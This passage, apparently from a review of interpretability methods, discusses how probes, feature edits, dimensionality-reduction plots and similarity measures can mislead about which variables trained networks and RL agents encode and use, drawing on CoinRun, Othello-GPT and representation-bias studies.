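It is also useful to apply a probe fitted on ordinary levels to the new frames without refitting it. If it predicted "coin" on 90% of the wall-only frames and 10% of the coin-only frames, its high score on ordinary levels would have come mainly from the wall.

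If the balanced coin probe succeeds, the coin can be decoded from the agent's features, but the agent may still not pursue it. Networks trained on ordinary CoinRun levels can develop features that respond to coins, enemies, buzzsaws and walls. To test whether the agent uses such a feature, the researcher needs levels where reaching the coin and reaching the right end require different moves, for example with the coin on a ledge behind the agent. The researcher can then edit the features to change the coin probe's reading without changing the wall probe's. If the agent pursues coins, editing the features to encode a coin behind it should make it turn back.

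This test measures how the trained network responds to unfamiliar frames. It can't show which variable the network's features represented during training, because nothing in the training levels distinguished one variable from the other.

### Variables that are used equally but encoded unequally

Even when two variables don't coincide, one can be much easier to see in the features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to report two unrelated properties of lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists, using a linear output for each.

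In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy property explains over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's features, and the hard one about 5%. These percentages measure how much of the variation in the features one can predict from a property's value.

The weaker trace didn't mean the network used the hard property less. The researchers took the average difference between the features with a property present and with it absent, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. This reversed the network's answers about that property without changing its answers about the other one, except after very large edits to the hard property. Smaller edits were enough for the hard property because its two values lay closer together in feature space. The size of the edit needed to change a network's behaviour is therefore a poor measure of a variable's importance.

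The imbalance arises partly because networks learn easy properties first. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it. A network can also compute a nonlinear property in several ways, each of which spreads the computation over different intermediate features. Properties present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. An agent might therefore encode a rare danger weakly even if it always responds correctly.

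The bias doesn't always favour the simplest variable. With one common optimiser, moderate dropout slightly reversed the bias by the end of training. In one image task, ordinary convolutional networks encoded colour most strongly, while residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, encoded shape most strongly. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent used a residual network but followed colour, so a researcher can't assume that the most strongly encoded variable guides behaviour.

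### Effects on plots and comparisons

Suppose the total variance of the features is 1, with 0.50 from an easy binary variable, 0.05 from a hard one and 0.45 from everything else. If both variables are evenly split and unrelated to the rest, the average squared distances between pairs of states are:

| Pair of states | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Same value of both variables | 0.9 |
| Different value of the hard variable only | 1.1 |
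| Different value of the easy variable only | 2.9 |

Any map based on distances will show the easy property much more clearly. In one network, keeping only the top two principal components preserved perfect accuracy on the easy property, but accuracy on the hard property stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. t-SNE showed the hard property somewhat better when there was only one easy property, but the hard property became difficult to find on the map once the network had learned enough easy ones.

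PLS can have the same problem if a researcher includes both labels. In the example above, if each variable has its own direction, its covariance with a standardised label is the square root of its variance. This is 0.71 for the easy variable and 0.22 for the hard one, so the first axis will follow the easy variable. A linear probe for the hard variable can still be perfectly accurate if there is little noise along that variable's direction.

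Comparisons between networks can also mislead. Representational similarity analysis measures the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two networks and checks how well the two sets of distances agree. By this measure, a network that had learned both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task. In some cases, networks trained only on hard tasks looked more similar to networks trained on easier tasks than to other networks trained on the same hard tasks. Two agents with similar features may therefore share only the simple variables.

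Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions don't fully solve this problem, because researchers often choose what to edit using methods that favour strongly encoded variables. An edit can confirm that one variable affects behaviour while others that matter remain undiscovered.

### The argument from separability to understanding

To argue from well-separated features to understanding, a researcher needs several premises, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

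| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The labelled variable matters for the task | An analysis of the task, for example showing that the best action depends on the variable |
| Training made the variable decodable | Probe scores on new episodes that exceed those for the raw input and an untrained network |
| The features encode this variable and not just one that coincides with it | Probe scores in situations where the two variables differ |
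| The agent uses the variable | Edits to the features that change its actions as predicted |
| The agent still encodes and uses the variable when irrelevant details change | The same probes and edits in unfamiliar situations |
| An agent that meets these conditions understands this part of its task | A philosophical argument about what understanding is |

Separability directly supports only the premise that a variable can be decoded from the agent's features, and only with the right baselines. A t-SNE or PLS plot gives weaker support because it can hide a variable the agent uses or exaggerate one it doesn't.

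Reward supports the premise about use without any probe in Allchin's parity task, because an agent has to keep count to beat random play consistently. It doesn't support the premise in the tasks that an agent can win using only the clock.

The evidence for Othello-GPT is unusually broad. It shows that the board state can be decoded from the model's activations and that the model uses it, and some of the evidence comes from unfamiliar situations, including boards that can't occur in a real game. The premise about unfamiliar situations fails for the sliding-puzzle agents, since even those with perfect probe scores on their training pictures could rarely solve puzzles with new pictures. The Sokoban agent falls between these cases, because its plans held up in some unfamiliar levels but researchers disagree about whether it evaluates those plans.

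No experiment can establish the last premise. Freeborn and a sceptic could agree on every result for Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether it understands the game.

A failed probe also can't prove that the agent doesn't use a variable, because a system can compute with information that no simple probe can read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a method for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces the correct encrypted result, but the encryption is designed to hide the values from anyone without the key. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that constraints of this kind may push trained networks towards simpler codes. If so, a failed probe is still some evidence that the variable is missing.
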